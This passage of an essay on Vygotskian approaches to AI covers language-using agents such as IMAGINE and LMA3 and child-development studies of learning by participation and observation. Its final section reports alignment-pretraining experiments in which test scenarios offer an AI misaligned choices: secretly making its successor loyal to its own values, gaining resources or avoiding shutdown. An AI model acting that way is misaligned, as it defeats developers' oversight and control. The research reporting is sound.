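The second part consists of extractive models, which use language the agent receives from others. A policy that takes instructions is one example. If people repeatedly ask an agent to grasp red objects, its policy learns to attend to colour and acquires something like the concept "red", even though nobody defined it. These agents can also recombine what they have learned. An agent that has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on the table can often grasp green objects and put blue ones on the table without further training.

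The third part is productive models, which let the agent generate the kind of language it used to receive. Colas and colleagues found four types in earlier research. A kitchen robot with all four could describe what it has done ("half the counter is clean"), make a plan ("empty the sink, then wash the pan"), explain a result ("the pan is greasy because the water was cold") and propose a goal ("clean the toaster as well"). In some agents, other components act on these sentences. In others the sentences go unused, but learning to produce them improves the agent's internal representations. The agents that had to predict explanations while looking for the odd object out are of the second kind.

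Colas and colleagues call only agents with productive models autonomous, because most agents with only extractive models still need someone to supply language when they are in use. A robot might clean a hob whenever it hears "clean the hob" but do nothing if nobody says it. With a productive model, it can give itself the instruction.

This criterion concerns where the language comes from when the agent acts, not how the agent learned to produce it. A pretrained language model can generate instructions, plans and explanations, and it learned to do so from text, without interacting with anyone. If such a model supplied the robot's inner speech, the robot would no longer need outside language, even though nobody had ever guided it. The criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer the participatory route. A reason would have to come from Vygotsky's claim about development, or from evidence that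 agents learn better with a partner.

### IMAGINE: turning descriptions into goals

IMAGINE is the clearest working example of the proposal. Colas, Karch and colleagues built it before they published the general architecture, and described it in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020). The agent is a hand in a flat simulated world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types, including dogs, cacti, sofas and water. The hand can move, grasp things and make living things grow by bringing food or water to animals and water to plants. The agent's partner is a simple program that stands in for a human caregiver.

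An episode begins when the agent chooses a goal expressed as a sentence, such as "grasp red lion". The partner then sets up a scene that contains a red lion and distracting objects. Colas and colleagues intended this as a model of the zone of proximal development, since the task is possible but not trivial. The partner never gives orders or rewards, but at the end of the episode it describes what the agent has achieved. If the agent grasped the lion, the partner might say "grasp red lion", "grasp red animal" and "grasp any red thing".

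The agent adds these sentences to its list of known goals and uses them to learn a reward function, which judges whether a sentence is true of a scene. For a final scene s and a known sentence g, the training labels are

r(s, g) = 1 if the partner used g to describe s
r(s, g) = 0 if the partner did not

The second line works because the partner normally mentions everything relevant that is true, so the agent can treat anything relevant the partner leaves out as false. Once it has learned the reward function, the agent can score its own attempts and learn more from its failures. If it reached for the lion and ended up holding a blue chair, it can still use the episode as practice for "grasp blue chair".

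The agent then invents goals by swapping words. After hearing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable because the sentences differ only in that word. It can therefore turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a goal nobody has mentioned. It spends half its episodes on known goals and half on imagined ones, and uses its own reward function to judge whether it has succeeded. Many imagined goals, such as "grow red lamp", are impossible.

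To test this, Colas and colleagues divided the 256 achievable goals into a training set, which the partner could describe, and a test set, which it never mentioned. On training goals in new scenes, agents succeeded about 95% of the time. On test goals, agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. The gain depended on a policy that treated a scene as a collection of separate objects with shared attributes. When the policy took in the whole scene at once, agents succeeded on test goals 15% of the time with imagination and 17% without it.

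Practising an imagined goal helped agents learn to grow plants. The partner described growing animals but never growing plants. At first, agents treated plants like animals and were as likely to bring them food as water. Once they had imagined growing plants and begun to practise it, their own reward function rewarded them only when they brought water, and they gradually brought water more often. They also tried to feed the furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll.

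Agents that imagined goals generalized about as well as agents that received a perfect list of the missing goals, even though only 45% of the imagined goals were achievable. Random strings of familiar words led agents to explore more but did not significantly improve their performance on the test goals.

Colas and colleagues also reduced the partner's involvement. When the partner had only a 10% chance of being present in each episode, agents that imagined goals did as well on the test goals as agents that always had a partner but didn't imagine goals. When the partner was present for the first 10% of training and then left permanently, the agents that imagined goals did significantly better than the agents that always had a partner but didn't imagine goals. Training with a partner early and then practicing alone seems to work well in this environment. This resembles the withdrawal of scaffolding,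 except that the partner left on a schedule whether or not the agent was ready.

These results are good evidence that language about outcomes can give an agent goals that it then pursues and extends alone. They are weaker evidence that participating in the interaction matters. The reward function learns from pairs of scenes and descriptions, which don't record who produced the scene, so it could in principle learn from pairs from another agent's experience. The comparisons vary how often the partner speaks and how much it says, but not whose behaviour it describes.

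There are still reasons to expect descriptions of the agent's own behaviour to work better. They concern situations that the agent can bring about, and they change as its skills change. The partner also sets up the scene to suit the goal the agent has just chosen, which isn't possible with a picture book. An experiment could separate these effects by giving a second agent the descriptions that a first agent's behaviour had prompted.

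The agent mainly learns from its partner which outcomes are worth naming. In 2022 Colas and colleagues argued that this transmits cultural biases, because the partner's descriptions focus on certain objects and actions, and so do the goals the agent then imagines. That seems right, but the culture transmitted is limited, because the partner's vocabulary comes from a short grammar written by the researchers and outcomes such as plants growing don't matter to anyone in Playground.

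### A language model in place of the partner

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used a version of ChatGPT as the partner, partly because their agent, LMA3, practises for 10,000 episodes in a kitchen and few people would be willing to describe them all. They present the language model as a crude model of human interests and common sense, and as an imperfect stand-in for the way people pass on culture.

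LMA3 acts by choosing text commands in a simulated kitchen with furniture, tools and ingredients. It has 25 steps per episode and starts with no goals. After each episode, the language model reads a record of what happened and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, whether or not it was pursuing them. In a separate step, the model checks this list and scores the goals the agent was pursuing. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises goals from these lists. After that, the language model also creates harder goals by combining two to four that the agent has already reached, such as frying a potato, roasting an apple and putting both on a dining chair.

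In each run, LMA3's agents discovered about 9,000 differently worded goals, compared with the 69 that Colas and colleagues had written by hand as a test. Many were near-duplicates, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple", but others went beyond the vocabulary of the simulated kitchen, such as tidying up by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. When Colas and colleagues searched the agents' stored action sequences with a perfect labelling program, they found sequences that achieved about 98% of the 69 test goals. The harder goals that the language model invented were less varied, and nearly all were recipes of some kind.

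A small amount of human advice also made the goals more varied and more complex. It consisted of replacing eleven simple examples in the language model's instructions with eleven more abstract ones, such as cooking several vegetables in different ways.

On 100 episodes that people had also judged, the language model missed 9% of real successes and credited 9% of failures as successes. These errors matter most for hard goals, where most attempts fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 attempts out of 100. At these error rates, the model would credit about nine of the 10 successes and about eight of the 90 failures, so nearly half of the rewards would be wrong. LMA3 also keeps only the shortest sequence of actions credited with reaching each goal, so a short sequence that the model wrongly credited could replace a longer one that worked.

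The table compares the partners in the two systems on the five features of participation.

| Feature | IMAGINE | LMA3 |
|---|---|---|
| The learner acts | Yes, by moving, grasping and bringing supplies | Yes, by choosing text commands |
| The response depends on the act | Yes, the partner describes how the episode ended | Yes, the language model describes and scores the episode |
| Scaffolding | Partly: the partner sets up a suitable scene but does not track the agent's competence | Partly: new goals build on goals already reached, but no help fades |
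| Both attend to the same situation | Barely: the partner has access to the scene | Barely: the language model reads a record of the episode |
| The partner holds the learner to account | No | No |

Replacing the scripted partner with a language model therefore keeps all of IMAGINE's features. The model's responses still depend on what the agent did, even though the model acquired all its information about kitchens before the agent existed. If contingency is what matters, a tutor trained on text can provide it.

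Accountability is missing from both systems. One of the goals LMA3 discovered was "waste food". The language model recorded it as an achievement, just as it recorded tidying the knife away, and the agent could then practise it. In a shared house, someone would have asked why the food was wasted. LMA3's tutor can label an action as wasting food, but it never prompts the agent to stop or explain itself. An agent could learn what hundreds of kitchen goals involve without learning which ones its housemates would resent.

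### How the proposal uses text

LMA3 does what Colas and colleagues had recommended a year earlier. Their 2022 paper describes large language models as imperfect cultural models that contain information about people's values, norms and customs, and proposes that agents use them to find goals, make plans and get advice when stuck. On this view, text provides much of the cultural content, and the agent acts on it, tests it and adds to it.

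Colas and colleagues want embodied agents to check what they learn from language models, since these agents can run experiments, and to be able to correct and extend their cultural models. Knowing that knives are usually kept in the kitchen saves a robot a lot of searching. But widespread belief that the sun goes round the earth held astronomy back for a long time, and language models also pass on falsehoods and stereotypes. For example, a robot given the advice to scrub every pan with steel wool could test it and find that it damages non-stick pans.

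The paper uses the phrase "mere exposure" in two different ways. In reviewing earlier systems, it says that mere exposure to structured language led to new abilities, including abstraction and breaking tasks into parts. Later, it warns that mere exposure to culture might not be enough. Both can be true, because an agent could learn to plan from language without learning to take part in a shared practice. However, the earlier claim refers to experiments, whereas the warning is a conjecture. The warning also comes just after a passage about combining language models with real human interaction, which suggests that a tutor might not be enough either if the learner isn't built to treat an aim as shared.

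### How teachable are these agents?

Sigaud and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether ordinary people could teach such agents as they teach children. They start from three ways children learn: a tutor sets every goal, the child discovers things alone, or a tutor steps in now and then to make the child's own discoveries more fruitful. Education researchers call the third guided play, and Sigaud and colleagues report that many believe it works best. Earlier research on how to teach machines had mostly produced agents that either depended on a tutor throughout or learned alone.

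Their checklist of nineteen properties covers eleven features of the learner, four of the tutor and four of the exchange between them. IMAGINE fully meets five, including setting its own goals and responding to social signals, and partly meets three. It doesn't model its tutor, and in the experiments its partner never tried to steer it towards particular goals. The checklist also marks it as lacking internalization, although the 2022 paper presents the same agent as an example of internalized language.

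Of the three systems that combine teaching with self-chosen goals, the highest-scoring is GANGSTR, an agent that arranges five blocks, paired with a tutoring method called Help Me Explore. It fully meets eleven of the nineteen criteria. The tutor keeps a map of the arrangements the agent has discovered. It first suggests one at the edge of that map and, if the agent succeeds, suggests a new one that requires moving just one more block. The agent remembers both and practises them alone. This is much closer to scaffolding than anything in IMAGINE or LMA3, because the tutor's suggestions depend on what this particular agent can already do.

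The researchers varied the share of episodes in which the tutor intervened from none to all, and a moderate share worked best. This is direct evidence, from an artificial agent, that a responsive tutor adds something to solitary practice and that too much tutoring hinders learning. But the tutor has a complete map of every arrangement of five blocks, and nobody has a map like that for living with other people. GANGSTR also doesn't use language, and it pursues whatever the tutor suggests without weighing the suggestion against its own goals.

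None of the three systems can recognize when someone is trying to teach it, learn by watching others, or work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The last ability matters a great deal in a kitchen, where a person who says "the hob's a bit greasy" is usually asking for something. An agent that takes the words literally will record that the hob is greasy and miss the request.

Sigaud and colleagues concluded that even an agent combining the abilities of all three systems with those of agents built for social inference would still lack proficient language. They saw an opportunity in the rapid progress of large language models, and LMA3 later relied on one. More recent work has also brought inner speech to agents that learn by imitation. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, describe a system called MIMIC that learns from recordings of people's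 behaviour. A model that handles both images and text first describes the different ways in which people in the recordings behave. MIMIC then learns to generate similar descriptions from its own recent history, and to choose its actions in light of them:

p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) p(m | s) dm

Here, s is the situation, m is a piece of inner speech and a is an action. The formula has the same structure as the earlier sum over a writer's possible aims, with inner speech in place of the aim. Two agents in the same situation can act differently because their inner speech differs. The agent produces a new piece of inner speech at regular intervals, and a designer can steer the agent by supplying the first piece.

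Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC on robotic manipulation and on Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. They report that it reproduced the variety of human behaviour better than other imitation methods. In Overcooked it also earned higher joint rewards, although its teammates were models of human players rather than people.

Measured against the checklist, MIMIC makes progress on learning from observation, which the three earlier systems lacked. It also has a productive model in the sense of the 2022 proposal, since it generates the language that guides it. But it doesn't set its own goals, and it needs no interaction with its environment or a tutor during training. Vygotsky's sequence runs from social speech through private speech to inner speech, and MIMIC starts with inner speech. If it tells itself to leave the counter free for its teammate, it learned to do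 so from another model's descriptions of other people's games, without anyone having asked it to move.

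## Do children need to take part in order to take up a culture?

MIMIC skips the early stages of Vygotsky's sequence, and perhaps children can skip some of them too. Developmental psychologists have compared children who interact with a responsive person with children who watch a recording, overhear a conversation or see someone act nearby. A responsive partner seems to matter a good deal for learning the sounds of a language, but less for learning what people are trying to do and what they think one should do, which is closer to learning a cultural goal.

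### Sounds

Young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of all the world's languages. Between six and twelve months, they get much worse at this for languages they don't hear. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse the decline in American nine-month-olds. They randomly assigned 32 infants to hear either Mandarin or English in twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Native speakers read children's books and played with toys in front of one to three infants at a time, often looking them in the eye and calling them by name. The mothers sat in the room but did not join in.

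The researchers then trained each infant to turn its head when one repeated Mandarin consonant changed to another, a contrast that English doesn't have. An infant who turned at the right moment got to see a mechanical toy. Ten infants from the Mandarin group and eleven from the English group completed the experiment. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where chance is 50%. After about five hours of Mandarin, the American infants did about as well as infants of a similar age in Taiwan, who had heard it all their lives.

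In a second experiment, another 32 infants had the same number of sessions with the same speakers, but on DVD, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. Among the 28 who finished, neither group did better than the infants who had heard only English, even though the recordings contained more Mandarin than the live sessions, about 50,000 syllables compared with an average of 33,000.

Kuhl and colleagues ran the live and recorded sessions as separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign infants to a person or a recording. The infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at about 3.5 for the live Mandarin speakers, 2.8 for the video and 1.5 for the sound alone. A live speaker also offers several things at once, including eye contact, replies and a shared interest in the toy, and the experiment can't show which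 of them mattered. Conboy (2015) describes a later experiment in which infants interacted with Spanish-speaking tutors on the same schedule and learned Spanish speech sounds, as measured by their brain activity. This is further evidence that infants can learn from live speakers, but it doesn't retest whether they fail to learn from recordings.

Research on babbling provides cleaner evidence about contingency. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment with nine-month-olds in which some mothers answered their infants' babbling with particular sounds. Other infants heard recordings of their mothers' responses that were not synchronized with their babbling. Only the infants who got timely answers began to use their mothers' sound patterns. Both groups heard their mothers' responses, so timing is the most likely explanation for the difference.

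However, a companion can help infants learn without teaching them. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports on research that reused the Mandarin videos with a procedure that gave infants a more active role. Judging by their brain responses, infants learned more from the videos when another baby was with them. The other baby couldn't have taught them Mandarin consonants, and the researchers attributed the effect to company increasing arousal, which in turn increases learning.

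This fits Kuhl's broader proposal, summarized in *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, that infants learn the statistical patterns of speech but the social brain gates this learning. A partner helps by directing the infant's attention, raising arousal and providing the right information at the right time. Social gating doesn't seem to apply to everything infants learn, though. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* mentions two similar declines in sensitivity that recordings alone reversed. Infants recovered their sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and to foreign musical rhythms after listening to a CD at home while their parents avoided drawing attention to it.

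### Words

It remains unclear whether an agent such as IMAGINE would learn as well from descriptions of another agent's behaviour. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) ran a similar test with toddlers in *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*. They taught made-up verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months, in person, over video chat or through a recording of a video chat with a different child. The recording contained the same sort of friendly conversation, but the speaker was responding to the other child.

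*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes a study in which an experimenter turned a toy in an unusual way and said, "I'm meeping this toy." The toddlers then saw two film clips side by side, one of which showed characters meeping, and a voice asked where the meeping was. Only the toddlers who had interacted with a responsive person, in the room or on a screen, learned the verbs. This suggests that it matters more whether the person responds to the child than whether they are physically present, though each group had only about a dozen children.

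A later experiment didn't support that conclusion. *Let's Chat* separately varied whether a speaker was present or on video and whether she responded to the toddler. Toddlers didn't learn a new word from the speaker on a screen, even when she responded to them. Georgene Troseth, one of the researchers, argues in Chalkbeat's *Study* (2019) that two-year-olds need an adult beside them to help them make sense of screens. During a video call with a grandmother, for example, a parent might ask what she is holding and what it's called. Responsiveness may therefore help only when the child already understands that the person on the screen is talking about something that concerns them both.

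Children can also learn words when nobody is talking to them. *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* reports an experiment in which 64 toddlers saw a speaker name an object, either for them or for another adult. They were more likely to learn the word as onlookers than when the speaker addressed them, both live and on video. This result counts against the view that a learner needs to be one of the people in the conversation.

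It also fits earlier work on overhearing by the psychologist Nameera Akhtar and others. According to *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output*, children aged two and a half can learn both nouns and verbs from other people's conversations. Children around two learned only the nouns, and some learned nouns even while busy with something else. But *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* notes that 18-month-olds learned an overheard label only when the two speakers were attending to the object together. So shared attention between other people can apparently help a child learn.

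In most of these experiments, though, the speaker repeated and stressed a single word, often while looking or pointing at the object, and the child had little else to attend to. Real conversations are messier, so *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) studied a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, where mothers carry their babies on their backs for most of the day and seldom talk to them. An earlier estimate was that Tseltal children under three hear less than four minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes of speech between other people.

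Foushee and Srinivasan tested 21 infants aged between 5 and 15 months, none of whom could walk yet. Each infant sat on its mother's lap in front of two pictures, such as a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed, heard a sentence through headphones and repeated it aloud. For each picture, the researchers calculated

d = (share of looking at the picture when the mother named it) − (share of looking at it when she named the other one)

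An infant who knows neither word should score about zero on average, even if it finds babies more interesting than corn. The mean score across the eight word pairs was 0.12. Mean scores were positive for every pair and for 17 of the 21 infants, and the scores were similar to those of American infants in earlier research.

The infants might have learned these nouns from the few minutes an hour when somebody did speak to them. Foushee and Srinivasan therefore tested respectful greetings that Tseltal adults use with one another but never with infants. The pictures showed faces, such as an old woman and a young man. Eleven of the 15 infants with enough data scored above zero, but the average across infants, 0.14, was not statistically significant. A second analysis that could use more of the trials gave a clearly positive result. It probably overstates the certainty, though, because it counted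 looking time in 20-millisecond slices, and neighbouring slices of a single glance aren't independent. The greetings are also loud, frequent and sung out in a distinctive way, which may make them easier to learn than most overheard speech.

Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that studies have linked vocabulary growth to the amount of speech addressed to children, but not to the amount they could overhear. Whose speech they overhear may matter. *Beyond adult speech*, a January 2026 review, reports that what children overhear from other children predicts their own speech better than either overheard adult speech or speech addressed to them. Being spoken to probably helps children learn words, but the Tseltal infants are good evidence that children don't need frequent one-to-one conversation to learn their first ones.

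Television seems to be a poor substitute for both. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes deaf parents who tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. People on television usually talk about things that are somewhere else, whereas an infant on her mother's back can hear the word for squash while someone is handing one over.

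### Goals

Children tend to copy what a person was trying to do rather than the failed attempts, as Yiu and colleagues noted. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff introduced a test of this in 1995. An adult tries and fails to do something with an object, for example because her hand slips off a jar lid, and then the child gets the object. Toddlers tend to complete the act, although they have never seen anyone succeed at it.

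Psychologists disagree about how much this reveals. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* discusses the objection that the task might measure whether children understand what the adult wants, rather than what she intends. Understanding either would be a first step toward adopting her goal. It is also unclear whether the demonstrator has to be human. Kuhl and colleagues cite Meltzoff's work as evidence that infants imitate goal-directed actions by people rather than by machines. But *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reports that infants as young as six and a half months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot.

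Seeing what someone wants also helps infants learn how to get it. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes an experiment with 70 infants aged 16 months, in five groups of 14. An experimenter played with a toy car until it rolled out of reach, then pulled it back with a rake. For one group, she first stretched out her arm and said "I can't get it". A second group saw only the ordinary demonstration, and the other three were controls, including one that saw no demonstration. *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that the infants who had seen what she wanted were more likely to learn to use the rake than those who saw only the ordinary demonstration.

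In these experiments, the adult doesn't correct the child or adjust the demonstration to the child's mistakes, so children can evidently work out a goal without that help. But a 16-month-old might well want to retrieve a toy car anyway. A child who opens a jar after watching someone fail has briefly adopted that person's goal, and the task doesn't show whether the child thinks people in general ought to open jars.

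### Norms

Children do draw conclusions of that kind by about age three. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. An adult took objects out of a bag and did something pointless with them, such as pushing one along with a piece of wood. In one condition, she said "Look!" and showed the action to the child. In another, a stranger at a nearby table did the same thing deliberately but ignored the child. In a third, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!"

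The child then had a turn with the objects, and nobody commented on how they used them. Finally, a puppet achieved much the same result in a different way, for example by holding the wood at another angle. The researchers recorded whether the child protested ("Not like this!"), taught the puppet the original way or told on it. Each child had four trials, so scores could range from 0 to 4. In the second experiment, the adult pulled rubbish out of a bin bag, such as a damaged snail shell and a crumpled sandwich paper, and used it as the objects. This gave children even less reason to think there was a proper way to use them.

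| What the child saw | Mean protest score, first experiment | Mean protest score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An adult showing the child the action | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger doing it deliberately nearby | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger doing it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents. Their protest scores did not differ significantly between teaching and observation alone. But with only 16 children in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit of teaching, and the average score was higher after teaching in both experiments. Even in the condition with the highest score, the average child protested in fewer than half of the trials.

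An earlier paper, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, found that three-year-olds could infer a norm without being taught or hearing words such as "right" and "wrong", as long as the adult acted as if the action were familiar. The bin-bag experiment removed that cue as well. Teaching may still affect how firmly children hold the rule, since Butler (2015) found that they use teaching cues to adjust the strength of the norms they infer.

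Children who learn norms this way can infer norms that nobody holds. Nobody held the norm about snail shells until the children invented it. Similarly, a child who watches her aunt rinse a cup three times might conclude that everyone must rinse cups three times. She could discover her mistake by rinsing a cup once and seeing that nobody minds. Other people's responses may therefore matter more for correcting mistaken norms than for acquiring norms, although the experiments didn't test this.

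Children can also learn something about accountability by watching. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment that measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen when infants are surprised. The infants showed surprise when others disapproved of and excluded someone who had behaved like everybody else, and when others approved of someone who had behaved differently. They seemed to expect conformity to bring approval, though children only start to object to violations themselves when they are older.

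*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* found that young children who only watch a group give more weight to what it does than to what it approves of when the two conflict. If everyone in a shared house praises clean counters but leaves crumbs on them, a watching child may well learn to leave crumbs.

Norms that require children to give something up are a harder test than norms about snail shells. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, found that children can infer such norms from a short time in a new setting and change how they behave there. Over the longer term, though, children seem to take up their own society's norms slowly. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, published in January 2026, notes that differences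 between societies in how children share start to grow only at around ages seven to ten. Either years of sharing with particular people or growing older might explain the delay.

### Learning by observing and pitching in

The psychologist Barbara Rogoff and her colleagues have studied communities where children normally learn by watching. They call this Learning by Observing and Pitching In, and describe it as common in Indigenous communities of the Americas. Children are present during adults' work and social life from an early age, and adults expect them to watch and to help when they are ready. *Resilient Cultural Practices in Mexican Immigrant Families* contrasts this with middle-class communities, where children typically contribute less and spend more time on activities meant to prepare them to contribute later.

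Children who learn this way seem to pay attention differently. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* summarizes experiments in which groups of three children, aged six to ten, learned a new activity. Children from Indigenous-heritage regions of Mexico often kept track of the demonstrator and another child at the same time, while Euro-American children tended to focus on one event. In another experiment, researchers gave children a toy and told them to wait while an experimenter demonstrated something. Indigenous-heritage children from Guatemala paid more attention to their surroundings than Euro-American children did.

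Children watch as part of a shared life in which they are expected to become useful. *Attention Paid by Children of Rural Mapuche, Urban Mapuche and Non-Indigenous Chilean Backgrounds* describes how observing leads children to contribute gradually more, motivated by their wish to cooperate. *Raising Helpful Children* reports that parents in many of these communities think children's help should not be forced. They hope that a child will become *acomedido*, which means noticing what others need and providing it. An acomedido child would see that her uncle was about to cook and move the dirty pan out of his way. Her goal is very close to that of leaving the kitchen clean for the next person, and she may have acquired it without explicit lessons.

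Such a child has several of the features that distinguished the housemate from the reader. She acts, she shares a situation with the people she learns from, and they come to rely on her. But she may have much less scaffolding from a tutor. Rogoff's account therefore weakens the case for equating participation with one-to-one tutoring. It doesn't make participation unimportant, because the children already have some part in the work they watch.

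Communities also differ in schooling, income and the kinds of work that children can see, and comparisons between them can't easily separate these influences. Even so, Rogoff's account suggests that designers might give an agent small but real jobs among people who are busy with their own, an option that the Vygotskian AI systems have mostly neglected.

### How far a watching child resembles a language model

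Most of the speech the Tseltal infants hear is meant for somebody else, as is nearly everything in a language model's training text, so they seem a promising analogy for pretraining. The analogy is imperfect because a watching child is less passive than a model in pretraining. She can look away, and she learns little from what doesn't hold her attention, whereas the pretraining loss counts every token.

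This difference weakens the Mandarin experiment as evidence against the text route. If the DVDs failed because they didn't interest the infants enough, that is no reason to expect text to fail with a language model. The amounts of language are also hard to compare. The infants who learned nothing from recordings had heard about 50,000 syllables, whereas pretraining can use trillions of tokens.

Other differences between children and models make it risky to infer that a model could learn by reading what children learn by watching. A child gets hungry, so squash matters to her before she knows the word for it. She has hands, so when she sees someone struggle with a jar, she can try it herself. She also belongs to the group she is watching, and its rules will soon apply to her. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) invited 104 children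 aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children gave up their own choice of items more often when someone presented an alternative as the norm than as a personal preference, even if that person was another child. Children who already care about doing things the accepted way only need to learn what it is. Pretraining can provide that information, but it doesn't give a model a child's reasons for acting on it.

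The experiments also don't show whether children could learn by observation if they had never taken part in social life. They vary whether a child has a responsive partner during a particular task, but every child has already been fed, comforted, played with and told off. A three-year-old who infers a norm from a stranger's action has had three years of other people's reactions to learn what norms are. Even the Tseltal infants, who hear very little speech addressed to them, spend their days against their mothers' backs. Taking part may be a past enabling factor of the kind that Di Paolo and De Jaegher described. Observation is often enough for a child to pick up a new word, aim or rule, but perhaps only because the child has already taken part in so much else. To test this, researchers would need a learner with no such history, and they could not ethically raise a child that way.

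## Can reading alone change what a language model pursues?

Although researchers cannot raise a child on recordings alone, they can train two language models that differ only in the documents they read. Several teams did so in 2026 to make AI systems better aligned, meaning more likely to act as their developers and users intend. They did not set out to test Vygotsky's ideas, but their experiments are the most direct tests of the text route, because social interaction can't explain a difference between models that differed only in their reading.

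"Reading" here mostly means training on documents such as articles, papers and stories. Many of the teams later trained their models on example conversations too, which are still part of the text route. But it makes a large difference that these examples show the assistant itself doing something, while documents usually describe or explain it.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Many texts describe machines that turn on their makers. A language model trained on these texts and then told that it is an AI might predict that an AI would betray people, and act that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents to the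 ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, lecture transcripts, film plots and so on, and each document explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always offered something that would help with almost any goal, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The model answered A or B. Small models tend to favour one position over the other, so the researchers presented the options in both orders, used four phrasings and averaged the results.

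| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the first column, the model had read thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The questions in the second column came from a separate source, and nobody wrote documents for them. The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the model had not just memorized answers to particular questions. But the new questions had the same format and were about the same kinds of temptation, so they were still close to what it had read.

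The earlier sum over a writer's possible aims suggests how this could work. With characters in place of aims, it becomes

p(misaligned choice) = Σ_c p(misaligned choice | c) × p(c | "You are an AI")

Suppose a language model can play only two characters, a trustworthy AI that makes the misaligned choice 5% of the time and a schemer that makes it 85% of the time. If ordinary text leaves the model equally likely to play either one, it makes the misaligned choice 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 45% of the time. If the added documents raise the probability of the trustworthy AI to 0.95, the rate falls to 9%. These probabilities are invented to fit the results, but the example shows that documents could change a model's choices just by changing how likely it is to play each character.

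Tice and colleagues then gave the models, which were still text predictors, the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. This narrowed the gap between the models, but most of it remained. On the questions with matching documents, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the misaligned choice 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. With added instructions to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9% and 34%.

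Reading about bad behaviour does not always make a model behave worse. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout its training made the misaligned choice 27% of the time, less often than the model that had read ordinary text. When the researchers added such documents only near the end, the figure was about 45%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

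Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices, and they acknowledge that this may be mainly because those documents resembled the test. For comparison, they tested a publicly available Olmo 3 model of about the same size, which made the misaligned choice 15% of the time. A model may therefore be able to reach a low rate of misaligned choices without special documents.

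### The same examples, different values

A Model Spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading about a spec affects what a model learns from later examples, starting with an experiment about cheese.

Two specs explained the same cheese preferences differently. In one, the model preferred certain cheeses because it valued affordable things, and in the other, because it valued things associated with America. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter base model was trained on synthetic documents about the first spec, and another copy on documents about the second. Both copies were then trained on the same example conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

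The examples did not cover art, transport or fashion, but the model that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in those areas. The model that had read about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models given the documents and general instruction training, but not the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why identical examples could lead to different values. For a possible value v,

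p(v | examples, documents) ∝ p(examples | v) × p(v | documents)

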